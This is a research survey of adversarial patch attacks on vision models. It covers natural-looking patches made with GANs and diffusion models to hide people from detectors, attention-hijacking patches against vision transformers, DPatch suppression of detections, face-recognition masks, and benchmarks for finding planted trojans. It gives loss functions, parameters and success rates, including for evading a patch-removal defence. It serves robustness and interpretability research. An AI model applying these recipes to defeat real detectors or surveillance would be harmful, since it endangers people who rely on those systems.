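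Of the 50,000 natural images in this experiment, 3,451 (6.9%) caused the intended error in at least half of the photographs. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% met the same threshold. Pieces of the target thus work better on the whole than images that SNAFUE selects, which is unsurprising, since SNAFUE filters out anything the network takes for the target. For 963 of the 5,000 pairs (about 19%), the best image reached the 50% mark.

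The success rates do not show how much the generated patches contribute. Screening more natural images improved the results, but varying the number of generated patches from 4 to 64 made little difference, which Casper and colleagues attribute to redundancy among the patches. Screening 300 randomly chosen natural images in the same way would separate the effect of the patches from that of the screening, but they report no such control.

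The method seldom worked between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, an error that could lead a car to miss a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 natural images caused the intended error in at least half of the photographs, although 54% did so in at least one. The generated patches usually succeeded more than half of the time on the same pairs of classes. This gap matters for explanations drawn from such patches. Either the collection of natural images contained no object with the right features, or the generated patches relied heavily on something that natural objects lack.

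SNAFUE can also return misleading or unclear sets of images. To make the classifier mistake a hippopotamus for an Indian elephant, it selected pictures of African elephants, which the filter had missed. The images for making it mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it was impossible to tell by looking which of these mattered. Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the description, using one model to caption the images and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries clearly captured the common feature in two of five sets.

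### Looking for faults that someone planted

Nobody knows in advance which mistakes an ordinary network will make, so it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting faults, known as trojans, in a network. They retrained a ResNet-50 on partly altered data so that 12 triggers would each cause a chosen error.

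Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network classify 95.8% of test images as "bullfrog". Four were styles. For example, repainting a photograph with the texture of elephant skin made the network classify it as "ice cream". The last four were real objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network classify the photograph as "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

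Casper and colleagues then ran nine methods that generate or select images for a given class, and showed the results to 1,000 people. Each participant saw either 10 images per trojan from one method or the images from all nine methods together. They then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best methods were SNAFUE, the BigGAN patches from 2021, a version of these patches that fine-tunes BigGAN's weights, and a visualisation of the target class drawn with a CPPN, a small network that produces smooth pictures. Pixel-optimised patches ranked between this group and the worst methods, which were TABOR, a tool for finding trojans, and two forms of feature visualisation with a Fourier parameterisation. The best single method led people to the right answer 49% of the time. None of the methods worked in general for styles, as expected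 for patches, since a style covers the whole image.

The benchmark gives limited support to the claim that generated patches are more informative. Participants picked from a list that included the true trigger, but an engineer looking for an unknown fault has no such list. Casper and colleagues also point out that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. They chose triggers that the general public would recognise, which favours methods that draw recognisable things, but a network may also have weaknesses that nobody could describe in words.

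*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on the benchmark. An improved version of the fine-tuned BigGAN, called RFLA-Gen2, set a new record in the multiple-choice test. The style triggers remained the hardest to find. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers, using any method they liked. These were all real objects: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

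| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Natural images that resemble generated patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Pixel optimisation with light smoothing | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Pixel optimisation, then a text description and a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Tests the network's sensitivity to words, without making images | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a fine-tuned BigGAN | 4 of 4 |

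Four triggers are too few to rank the methods, and the guesses depended on the guessers' skill. Still, pixel optimisation found three of the four without a generator, while SNAFUE found one. Prototype Generation deliberately constrains its images very little. It argues that strong constraints make features easier to recognise but can also add sensible-looking details that the network never learned.

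The two entries that found all four triggers also both compared the tampered network with an ordinary one. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the tampered network was to them, and the RFLA-Gen2 team looked for classes that only the tampered network confused. Such a comparison removes the features that any ImageNet classifier would associate with the target class and leaves those that the retraining added. But an engineer who suspects an accidental fault usually has no sound copy of the network to compare it with.

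## Patches made with diffusion models

Diffusion models give an attacker more to adjust than GANs, where latent search usually changes only one vector. The attacker can change the starting noise, a partly denoised image, or a finished image after adding noise back to it. A text prompt can also specify what the patch should show. Researchers have tested such patches mostly on person detectors, where the aim is to hide whoever wears the patch. There is much less evidence on image classifiers.

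### Steering the denoising steps

Stable Diffusion compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture into 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, while the latent vector of Doan and colleagues' flower GAN has 128. A search over so many more numbers can easily drift to values that no natural picture would have, so the attacker needs some way to constrain the search.

To save computation, attackers usually denoise with DDIM, a method that can skip most of the steps. If $x_t$ is the picture at noise level $t$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ is the noise that the network predicts in it, a step down to a lower level $s$ is

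$$x_s=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

The fraction is the network's current estimate of the clean picture, and the rest of the formula mixes that estimate with a smaller share of the same noise. If a clean pixel has the value 0.8, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.36, the noisy value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.28. If the network predicts the noise correctly, its estimate of the clean pixel is (1.28 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.8. If it predicts 0.9 instead, the estimate is about 0.93, and later steps can correct the error.

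### Adding noise and removing it again

Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, first use Stable Diffusion to draw an ordinary picture from a prompt, such as a request for a photo of a Pomeranian. They then repeat these steps:

1. Add random noise to the patch, up to level 500 of 1,000.
2. Denoise it in three large steps, with the same prompt.
3. Paste the result onto the people in a batch of photographs, with random changes of lighting and contrast.
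4. Compute the highest "person" score in each photograph and add a total-variation penalty.
5. Pass the gradient back through the detector and the three denoising steps, and adjust the patch's latent numbers.

The objective is

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{det}(A(P',x))\big]+\lambda\,TV(P'),\qquad P'=\mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{noise}(P),c)$$

where $P$ is the patch and $c$ the prompt. The detector receives only $P'$, so a fine pattern in $P$ helps only if it survives both the noise and the denoising. The noise is different each time, which makes it act like one more random transformation in EOT.

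At noise levels below about 300, the patches resembled those that Hu and colleagues had found with a GAN. Above about 700, the gradients became too weak to guide the search. At level 1,000, nothing of $P$ remains in the noisy picture, so changing $P$ has no effect. Lin and colleagues recommend levels between 400 and 600.

A dog patch made for the detector YOLOv4-tiny reduced its average precision on the INRIA photographs from 100% to 8.5%. An unoptimised picture reduced it only to 63.8%. Dropping the prompt after the first picture lowered the score only slightly further, to 8.2%, and the patch no longer looked natural.

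The diffusion patch's natural appearance also helped it evade Segment and Complete, a defence that finds and removes patches. With this defence, YOLOv2's average precision rose from 2.7% to 24.5% for a pixel-optimised patch and from 12.1% to 16.3% for a GAN patch, but stayed at 11.6% for the diffusion patch. Lin and colleagues suggest that the defence failed because it was trained on noisy patches. If so, retraining it on natural-looking ones might restore some protection.

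### Searching the starting noise

In *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder and a diffusion model on about 5,000 photographs of cats, so the model can generate little else. Their method, the Latent Diffusion Patch, uses no text. It searches for starting noise that the model turns into a cat image that hides people from a detector.

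The latent space has 64 × 64 × 20 = 81,920 numbers. The attack does not adjust the noise $Z$ directly. It adjusts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distribution that supplies the noise:

$$Z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,I)$$

The gradient flows from the detector through the image decoder and the denoising steps to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. During training, the diffusion model always started from noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a penalty keeps the search close to those values:

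$$L_{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\log\sigma^2-1\big)$$

When $\sigma$ is 1, the penalty is 0 for a mean of 0, 0.5 for a mean of 1 and 4.5 for a mean of 3. The printed formula has $\mu$ instead of $\mu^2$, presumably by mistake, because it would give a mean of −3 a penalty of −1.5 and push the search away from ordinary noise. The full loss also penalises total variation and colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

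The diffusion patches were about as strong as GAN patches on some detectors and weaker on others. They reduced average precision to 11.7% on YOLOv2, compared with 12.1% for Hu and colleagues' GAN patch, but only to 15.5% on YOLOv4-tiny, compared with 8.7%. For YOLOv4, Chen and colleagues report 19.3% in one table and 26.3% in another. The GAN patch's 22.6% lies between these figures, so it is unclear which method did better on that detector.

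They also printed patches and had people hold them 2 to 3 metres from a phone camera. They report 75% success indoors against YOLOv3. The detector labelled the patch as a cat, so a patch can keep features that a detector associates with cats while still hiding its holder from the detector. By contrast, according to Chen and colleagues, detectors had not recognised the GAN's Pomeranian as a dog.

### Starting from a chosen picture

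In both of these attacks, the generator determines the exact picture. *DiffPatch* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from a reference picture that the attacker supplies. The method is called BadPatch in later versions of the paper.

The program runs DDIM backwards to find the noisy latent from which the model would redraw the reference picture. It runs only 25 of the usual 50 steps back, because with more steps the picture tended to lose its subject during optimisation.

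Reversing the steps is not enough to recover the picture, because Stable Diffusion exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step it predicts the noise once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty text $\varnothing$, and combines the two:

$$\tilde\varepsilon=w\,\hat\varepsilon(c)+(1-w)\,\hat\varepsilon(\varnothing)$$

The usual $w$ of 7.5 amplifies small differences between the two predictions, and the errors add up from step to step. Null-text inversion corrects this by adjusting the numbers that represent the empty text, separately for each step, until denoising reproduces the reference picture almost perfectly.

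Only then does the attack begin. It adds a change $\delta$ to the half-noised latent $z$ and limits every entry:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{det}(A(G(z+\delta),x))\big],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le b$$

Here $G$ stands for the 25 denoising steps and the decoder, and $b$ is normally 0.5. The bound $b$ resembles the $\epsilon$ bound on faint pixel changes, but it applies to the latent numbers, so the patch's pixels can still change a lot. A mask keeps the changes within the subject's outline, which also allows patches that are not square.

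Backpropagating through 25 denoising steps would use too much memory, so Wang and colleagues leave the noise-predicting network out of the gradient. Each step then contributes only a factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$, and the product of all the factors is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T/2}}$, where $T/2$ is the halfway level. The gradient at the noisy latent is therefore the gradient at the finished latent multiplied by a constant, and it doesn't reflect how the network would respond to a change in the noisy latent. The network affects the search only through the forward pass, which runs all 25 steps before each update.

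Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, tried a similar shortcut in attacks on whole images. It cut time by 50% and graphics memory use by 75%, and the success rate stayed high.

### What a stronger attack costs

Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure how closely each patch still matched its caption. Loosening the bound $b$ made the attack stronger and the match weaker.

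| Bound on the latent change | Attack success (%) | CLIP similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57.0 | 75.6 |
| 0.5 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| 0.7 | 67.4 | 63.9 |

The first increase raises success by 6.0 points and lowers similarity by 2.4 points. The second raises success by 4.4 points but lowers similarity by 9.3, which is why the paper uses 0.5.

An attacker can also use the finished patch as the reference picture for a second round.

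| Detector | Success, one round (%) | Success, two rounds (%) | Similarity, one round (%) | Similarity, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9 | 86.1 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 69.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 60.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 38.5 | 72.9 | 60.8 |

The second round's bound limits changes from the first round's patch, so the total change can exceed 0.5. On Faster R-CNN, the second round raised attack success by only 1.2 points and lowered similarity by 12.1 points. The main results nevertheless use two rounds.

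### Comparisons under the same conditions

Wang and colleagues also tested several patches made for YOLOv4-tiny on the same photographs. T-SEA is a method without any constraint on appearance.

| Patch | Average precision (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference picture, not optimised | 47.8 | 36.9 |
| T-SEA | 12.2 | 56.8 |
| GAN latent search (Hu and colleagues) | 13.7 | 78.9 |
| Diffusion to Confusion | 15.6 | 75.0 |
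| DiffPatch, one round | 12.3 | 75.5 |
| DiffPatch, two rounds | 9.2 | 79.1 |

A stronger attack has a lower average precision and a higher success rate. DiffPatch beats the GAN patch on average precision after one round, but on success rate only after the second, by 0.2 points. The two measures also give conflicting results for T-SEA. A patch can do well on one measure and poorly on the other because the success rate uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, whereas average precision depends on the whole ranking of confidence scores.

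The GAN patch is slightly stronger than Diffusion to Confusion on both measures here. Lin and colleagues had found the reverse on the same detector, with 8.45% average precision for their patch and 8.67% for the GAN's. They also trained both methods on INRIA, on a second dataset called MPII, and on a mixture, and tested every patch on all three. The diffusion patch was stronger in seven of the nine combinations, but not when trained on INRIA and tested on MPII or the mixture.

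Diffusion models thus do not consistently make stronger patches than GANs against this detector. The evidence that diffusion patches look better is more convincing, although it depends on how researchers measured appearance.

### How researchers scored naturalness

Lin and colleagues asked 114 people whether individual patches looked natural. Their own patch received 69.29% of the votes, the GAN patch 14.03% and a pixel-optimised patch 2.63%. These shares correspond to 79, 16 and 3 votes out of 114, so each method was probably represented by a single picture, and the ranking may depend on which pictures the researchers chose. Participants had also seen examples of what counted as a natural patch before they voted.

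The same people then compared pairs of patches made for the same detector, one from each method. Between 64% and 93% preferred the diffusion patch, depending on the detector. This comparison is better evidence because it covers six detectors and the diffusion patches were at least as strong as the patches they were paired with.

Chen and colleagues ran two surveys, each with 30 people, who scored patches out of 100. They report a score of 87.3% for their own patches. One survey mixed three patches with three photographs of real cats. This is a harder test than a comparison with noisy patches, but three patches are a small sample.

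As in the flower survey by Doan and colleagues, participants rated the patches themselves and not how well they suited a scene.

CLIP similarity takes little compute and is repeatable, but it measures what a picture shows, not whether it looks untouched. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between two lists. Wang and colleagues compared each patch with its caption, and Lin and colleagues compared each optimised patch with the picture it started from. A dog with a distorted paw may still score highly as a dog. Conversely, when Lin and colleagues used very high noise levels, the pictures looked good but scored lower because they no longer matched the original subject. CLIP is also a neural network, so a patch optimised to mislead another network could affect CLIP's score in ways that people would not notice.

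### Few tests on image classifiers

Few diffusion-made patches for ordinary image classifiers seem to have been published. The best-documented example dates from 2023. Xue and colleagues attacked the classifier ResNet-50 with printed patches, using a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without text. Like Lin and colleagues, they add noise to the patch and remove it again before the model under attack processes it:

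$$\min_x\; J\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\tau(\mathrm{denoise}(\mathrm{noise}(x)))\big]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the patch, $J$ is the attack's loss, and $\tau$ places the patch in a scene with random position, size and lighting. Only two denoising steps follow the added noise, so the patch stays close to its starting picture.

Xue and colleagues made two patches. One started from a picture of a green apple and was meant to make the classifier give a computer mouse any wrong label. The other started from a picture of a cat and was meant to make it label a backpack "Yorkshire terrier". Both worked in the published photographs, and they look smoother than patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues. But Xue and colleagues give no success rate for the printed patches and no ratings by viewers. The second patch's starting picture was also fairly close to its target, since cats and small terriers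 both have fur, ears and eyes.

They did measure how often faint changes to whole images fooled a classifier. One test protected a ResNet-50 with a purifier, which adds noise to each input and then removes it with a diffusion model. A standard attack succeeded on 35% of images, and their own method, which produces realistic images, succeeded on 72%. Patches optimised to survive denoising might have a similar advantage, but the test did not include any.

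*From Vulnerability to Robustness (2025)*, a survey of patch attacks, lists prompt-guided patches made with diffusion models as the latest development in its timeline. Other work from 2025 used different methods against ImageNet classifiers. Kazoom and colleagues trained a generator that needs only one pass to make a patch. *IAP* (2025) optimises hard-to-see changes within a region covering 14% of the image. *NatADiff* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, but it generates whole images rather than patches, taking about 103 seconds for each.

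The closest case from 2025 is face recognition. A face recognition model turns a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for known people. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SAP-DIFF*, make masks that cause such a model to mistake one person for another. They add a little noise to the latents of both faces and blend them:

$$p_0=(1-a)\,z_{source}+a\,z_{target}$$

During denoising, one loss suppresses the wearer's features and another pushes the patch towards the target's. A third loss compares the model's output for the masked face with its output for the target. The attacker can query the model for these outputs but does not have its weights.

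Reported success rates rose by an average of 45.66% over earlier methods, with about 40% fewer queries. However, this is weak evidence that disguised patches work, because the mask contains features of the target's face from the start, and part of the effect may come from the model recognising those features.

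## How well patches work on models they were not made for

Most published success rates for patches were measured on the model used to make them. In practice, the attacker may not know which model a camera feeds. A few studies have tested patches on other models, but their results are hard to rank because the tests differ so much. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) surveyed 94 physical attacks and called for standard benchmarks and evaluation criteria.

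### Why success rates cannot be ranked directly

A difference in patch area alone can decide which of two patches succeeds more often. LaVAN patches covered about 2% of the image, the BigGAN patches of Casper and colleagues covered 6.25%, and the natural images that SNAFUE used as patches covered about 15%. In Hayes's tests on Inception-v3, the toaster patch succeeded about four times as often when it covered 10% of the image as when it covered 2%.

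Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that patches fooled ResNets more often near the centre of the image than in the corners, even when the main object was in a corner. Position made little difference on a vision transformer. Testing patches only in the corners therefore makes a ResNet look more robust than it is.

The choice of target class also matters, as Karmon and colleagues' strong "baseball" patch and weak "volcano" patch showed. The reported success rate also depends on how success is defined. When Pintor and colleagues applied their patches to Inception-v3, the network misclassified 58.8% of the images. It ranked the target class first in 10.6% and among its top five classes in 31.7%. A researcher could report any of these figures as the success rate, but the first overstates the patches' effect because the network misclassified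 30.4% of the images without a patch.

### ImageNet-Patch: the same ten patches for every model

ImageNet-Patch removes most of these differences by testing every model in the same way. Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, each for a different target class, such as "banana", "cup" or "electric guitar". Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 image. They optimised every patch on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre.

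To test a new model, a researcher pastes each patch onto the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again with random rotations and shifts, and runs the model on the resulting 50,000 images. This needs no gradients or further optimisation. Pintor and colleagues tested 127 models and give detailed figures for 15, in five groups of three. The table shows the average for each group in percent.

| Models | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target class first | Target class in top five |
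|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to make the patches | 61.3 | 16.5 | 43.2 | 70.3 |
| Standard training | 71.0 | 47.4 | 7.1 | 24.2 |
| Adversarial training | 60.0 | 45.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Training on altered images | 67.3 | 43.9 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Training on more data | 79.5 | 66.9 | 4.7 | 21.6 |

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures transfer by dividing a patch's success rate on other models by its success rate on the model it was made for. The same calculation for the standard networks gives 7.1/43.2, or about 16%. The patches still raise the target's score on these networks, since the target reaches the top five in almost a quarter of the images, but usually not by enough to rank it first.

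Adversarially trained networks lost 14.5 points of accuracy but almost never predicted the target class. Their errors may come largely from the patch covering or cluttering the picture, which an unoptimised patch would also do.

Pintor and colleagues also tested random patches on the same models. With random patches, a model's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on clean images. With optimised patches, the models were more scattered around the line, and the adversarially trained ones kept more of their accuracy than the line predicted. Pintor and colleagues conclude that optimised patches are more effective than random ones. But they show the comparison only in plots, without an average difference, so it is hard to say how much of each drop in the table is due to optimisation.

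Results also vary widely within the groups. Among the networks trained on altered images, one lost 13.7 points and another lost 37.5. The second network's clean accuracy, 56.6%, is almost the same as AlexNet's, so it may be a variant of AlexNet, in which case it would be close to a model the patches were made for.

A model that scores well on this benchmark may still be unsafe, because an attacker with access to the model could make a stronger patch for it. Pintor and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a quick first check.

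### The same patches in noisy images

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, combined the ImageNet-Patch patches with three kinds of image noise. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount, shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. They tested ten classifiers on 5,000 images. The table shows the results for five of the classifiers, in percent.

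| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and shot noise | Patch and impulse noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 46.1 | 77.2–78.3 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 11.7 | 38.9–39.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 27.7–30.3 |
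| ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 0.7 | 4.1–5.7 |
| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 0.7 | 8.7–10.8 |

The accuracy figures cannot show whether patches and noise strengthen each other, because the comparison does not include noise without a patch. Noise alone might cause much of the drop in accuracy.

The attack success figures are more informative because they appear to count only images that the model assigned to the patch's target class, which noise alone would rarely cause. On ResNet-50, adding noise roughly quadrupled the attack success rate, probably because noise weakens the evidence for the correct class in the rest of the picture and makes it easier for the patch to outweigh. Tests on clean photographs may therefore underestimate how well a patch transfers to poor-quality camera images.

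The attackers made these patches on three convolutional networks. ResNet-50 lost 21.9 points to them, while the two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, lost only 2.4 and 2.0. The patches therefore transferred poorly to transformers, but the result does not show whether a patch made for a transformer would work. *Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that patches made against convolutional object detectors can transfer to transformers.

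### How one block can take over a transformer's attention

A vision transformer converts each block of the image into a list of numbers called a token. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 tokens, and most models add a class token that collects evidence for the label. In each layer, the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ from every token. The new content of token $i$ is a weighted average of all the values:

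$$u_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$.

Suppose all 196 keys match a query equally well, with a score of 0. Each token then has an attention weight of about 0.5%. If a patch covers one block and raises its key's score to 10, the weight of that block's token becomes $e^{10}/(e^{10}+195)$, or 99.1%. In average pooling, each position has a fixed weight of $1/N$, so a patch can change the evidence at a position but not its weight.

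For the patch to dominate the whole image, its key has to match most queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* why this can be easy. In trained transformers, the queries often form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. An attacker who moves one key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for nearly all the queries.

Ordinary gradient attacks make little use of this weakness. A patch can affect the output through its value or through the attention weights, but the softmax makes the gradient through the weights very small. In the transformer classifiers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, it was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, therefore also maximises the patch's average score before the softmax:

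$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{q_j\cdot k_{i^*}}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $i^*$ is the patch's token and $n$ is the number of queries. The attack combines this score over all layers, giving the most weight to layers where the score is already high. Another version uses only the class token's query.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Each had a 16 by 16 pixel patch made for it and placed in the top left corner, exactly over one block. The patch covered 0.5% of a 224-pixel image and 0.17% of a 384-pixel one. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with a different procedure. The table shows accuracy in percent.

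| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384 pixels | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 82.0 |
| Random search without gradients | 70.8 | 49.8 | 65.9 | 57.3 |
| Gradient attack | 55.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 16.8 |
| Momentum and class-token attention | – | 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.1 |

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, caused most of the extra drop in accuracy at 224 pixels. The attention term mattered more for the larger images. *Patch-Fool* (2022) uses a rival loss that maximises attention after the softmax, where the gradients are weak. In the same test, that loss left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy, while the momentum attack, which does not target attention, left it with 3.1%.

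### Which network is more robust depends on the attack

Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that the corner placement in these tests favours ResNet-50. The networks also had different training procedures. Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training pairs of networks of similar size and accuracy with the same procedure. They then attacked only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly.

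The attack fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6% when it used one 16 by 16 pixel patch, made for each image and aligned with a block. With two such patches, the rates rose to 95.4% and 59.3%. ResNet-50 was more vulnerable than DeiT-small to natural corruptions such as blur and noise. When Gu and colleagues applied these to 96 of the 196 blocks, ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2% of images and DeiT-small 7.4%. Attention helps a transformer ignore damaged blocks, but an attacker can also direct that attention to a harmful block.

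Two further experiments support this explanation. MLP-Mixer, which also processes the image in blocks but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, making it about as robust as a ResNet. Gu and colleagues also made transformers more robust, with little loss of clean accuracy, by dividing the attention scores by a constant $T$ greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example above, $T=2$ lowers the patch's score from 10 to 5 and its weight from 99.1% to 43%.

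They also repeated the gradient test that Karmon and colleagues had used to argue that patches do not stand out. On ResNet-50, the largest gradient fell inside the patch in only 0.17% of cases, similar to what Karmon and colleagues had found. On DeiT-small, the largest gradient fell inside the patch in 8.3% of cases, although the patch covered only 0.5% of the image. The earlier result therefore does not carry over to transformers.

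These attacks depend on precise placement. A patch made for DeiT-small still worked on about 8% of images when moved by one block, but on less than 0.3% when moved by one pixel. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at positions that did not line up with the blocks, the fooling rate was 47.9%, still higher than for ResNet. Most of the weakness therefore remains without alignment, as long as the attacker makes the patch for that exact position.

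The patches hardly worked on other images or other models, whether or not they were aligned. A transformer is therefore very vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights and can make a new patch for each image, but much less vulnerable to a sticker made on convolutional networks. The studies disagree about whether transformers or convolutional networks are more robust largely because they tested different attackers.

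Gu and colleagues found Swin transformers as robust as convolutional networks to patches the size of a single block. They suggest that this is because Swin transformers compute attention within small windows, so one block cannot attract attention from the whole image. A larger patch can fill much more of a window, which may remove this protection.

### Can a patch hide objects elsewhere in the picture?

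Brown and colleagues expected an object detector to report a toaster patch as a toaster and to leave its other detections unchanged. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the toaster patch into a scene, and the detector Faster R-CNN still recognised all the objects. This agrees with the prediction about other detections, but it is only one published example. It may not test whether a detector would report the patch as a toaster, because the detectors in the paper's main experiments were trained on PASCAL VOC, which has no toaster class.

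The outcome was very different when Liu and colleagues optimised a patch against the detector itself. Their method, DPatch, treats the patch as the only object in the picture:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[L(A(x,s,p);\,\hat y,B)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the detector's training loss, $s$ is the patch's shift, $\hat y$ is the target class and $B$ is a box around the patch. Every real object the detector finds counts as an error, so the optimisation suppresses those detections.

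Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain objects and then classifies them. When a DPatch was placed in the corner of the image, the proposed regions gathered around it. A 20 by 20 pixel patch with the target class "tv" reduced the detector's mean average precision, the average over all classes, from 75.1% to 0.98%. The patch is much too small to have covered most of the objects.

The patch's effect depended heavily on its target class. After the same number of training rounds, a "cow" patch left the detector's score at 0.38%, while a "boat" patch left it at 33.5%. Position made almost no difference. With a "bike" patch, the score was 25.1% when the patch was in a fixed corner and 25.5% when it was placed at random.

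DPatch also transferred well between detectors. A patch made on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 1.7%, and one made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's score from 65.7% to 0.02%. These detectors were all trained on the same photographs. Patches made on detectors trained on a different collection, COCO, were weaker and reduced scores to 28.0% and 24.3%.

Liu and colleagues report some scores inconsistently, but the detectors found almost nothing whichever figures are correct. For an untargeted patch on Faster R-CNN, they give a score of 0 in one place and 2.9% in another. For YOLO they report 0, but their results for the individual classes average about 3.4%.

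Lovisotto and colleagues found a similar remote effect in DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. They placed a 64 by 64 pixel patch, less than 0.64% of the image, near the top left corner of each of 100 COCO photographs. They ignored any object if the patch covered more than half of its box, so the results mainly reflect objects elsewhere.

An ordinary gradient attack lowered the score of DETR with a ResNet-101 from 54.4% to 31.8%, and adding the attention loss lowered it to 2.1%. The attention loss alone lowered the score just as much, even though it targeted only the transformer's first layer and ignored the detector's output. For DETR with a ResNet-50, the combined attack lowered the score to 21.0%.

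The 2017 prediction holds for patches optimised to fool classifiers but not for patches optimised against detectors, because detectors also use information from the whole picture to decide where objects are.

### CLIP-type classifiers and vision-language models

A CLIP-type model can classify a picture by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class and choosing the closest match. Users can change the classes without retraining the model, so an attacker can target the picture's features instead of a particular label.

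Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, did this with a universal patch for infrared images. The patch is a grid of curved black lines, because an infrared camera blurs fine detail. They first computed the average features $\mu$ of ordinary pictures of people and the main directions $U$ in which those features vary. The most important part of their objective makes the features $z'$ of a patched picture leave those directions:

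$$r=\big\|(I-UU^{\top})(z'-\mu)\big\|^2$$

For example, suppose the features are two numbers, and pictures of people vary only in the first. A patch that shifts the features by (3, 2) from the average gets a score of $2^2=4$, because the shift of 3 looks like ordinary variation and isn't counted.

The method uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients, but it still needs the model's internal image features, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. Each side of the patch is a quarter of the person's height. If the box around the person is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide, the patch covers about 16% of the box.

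Hu and colleagues tested 300 images of people and counted a success whenever the model chose one of the 79 other classes. All figures are in percent.

| Model | New patch | Best earlier infrared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.3 | 22.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.7 | 34.0 |
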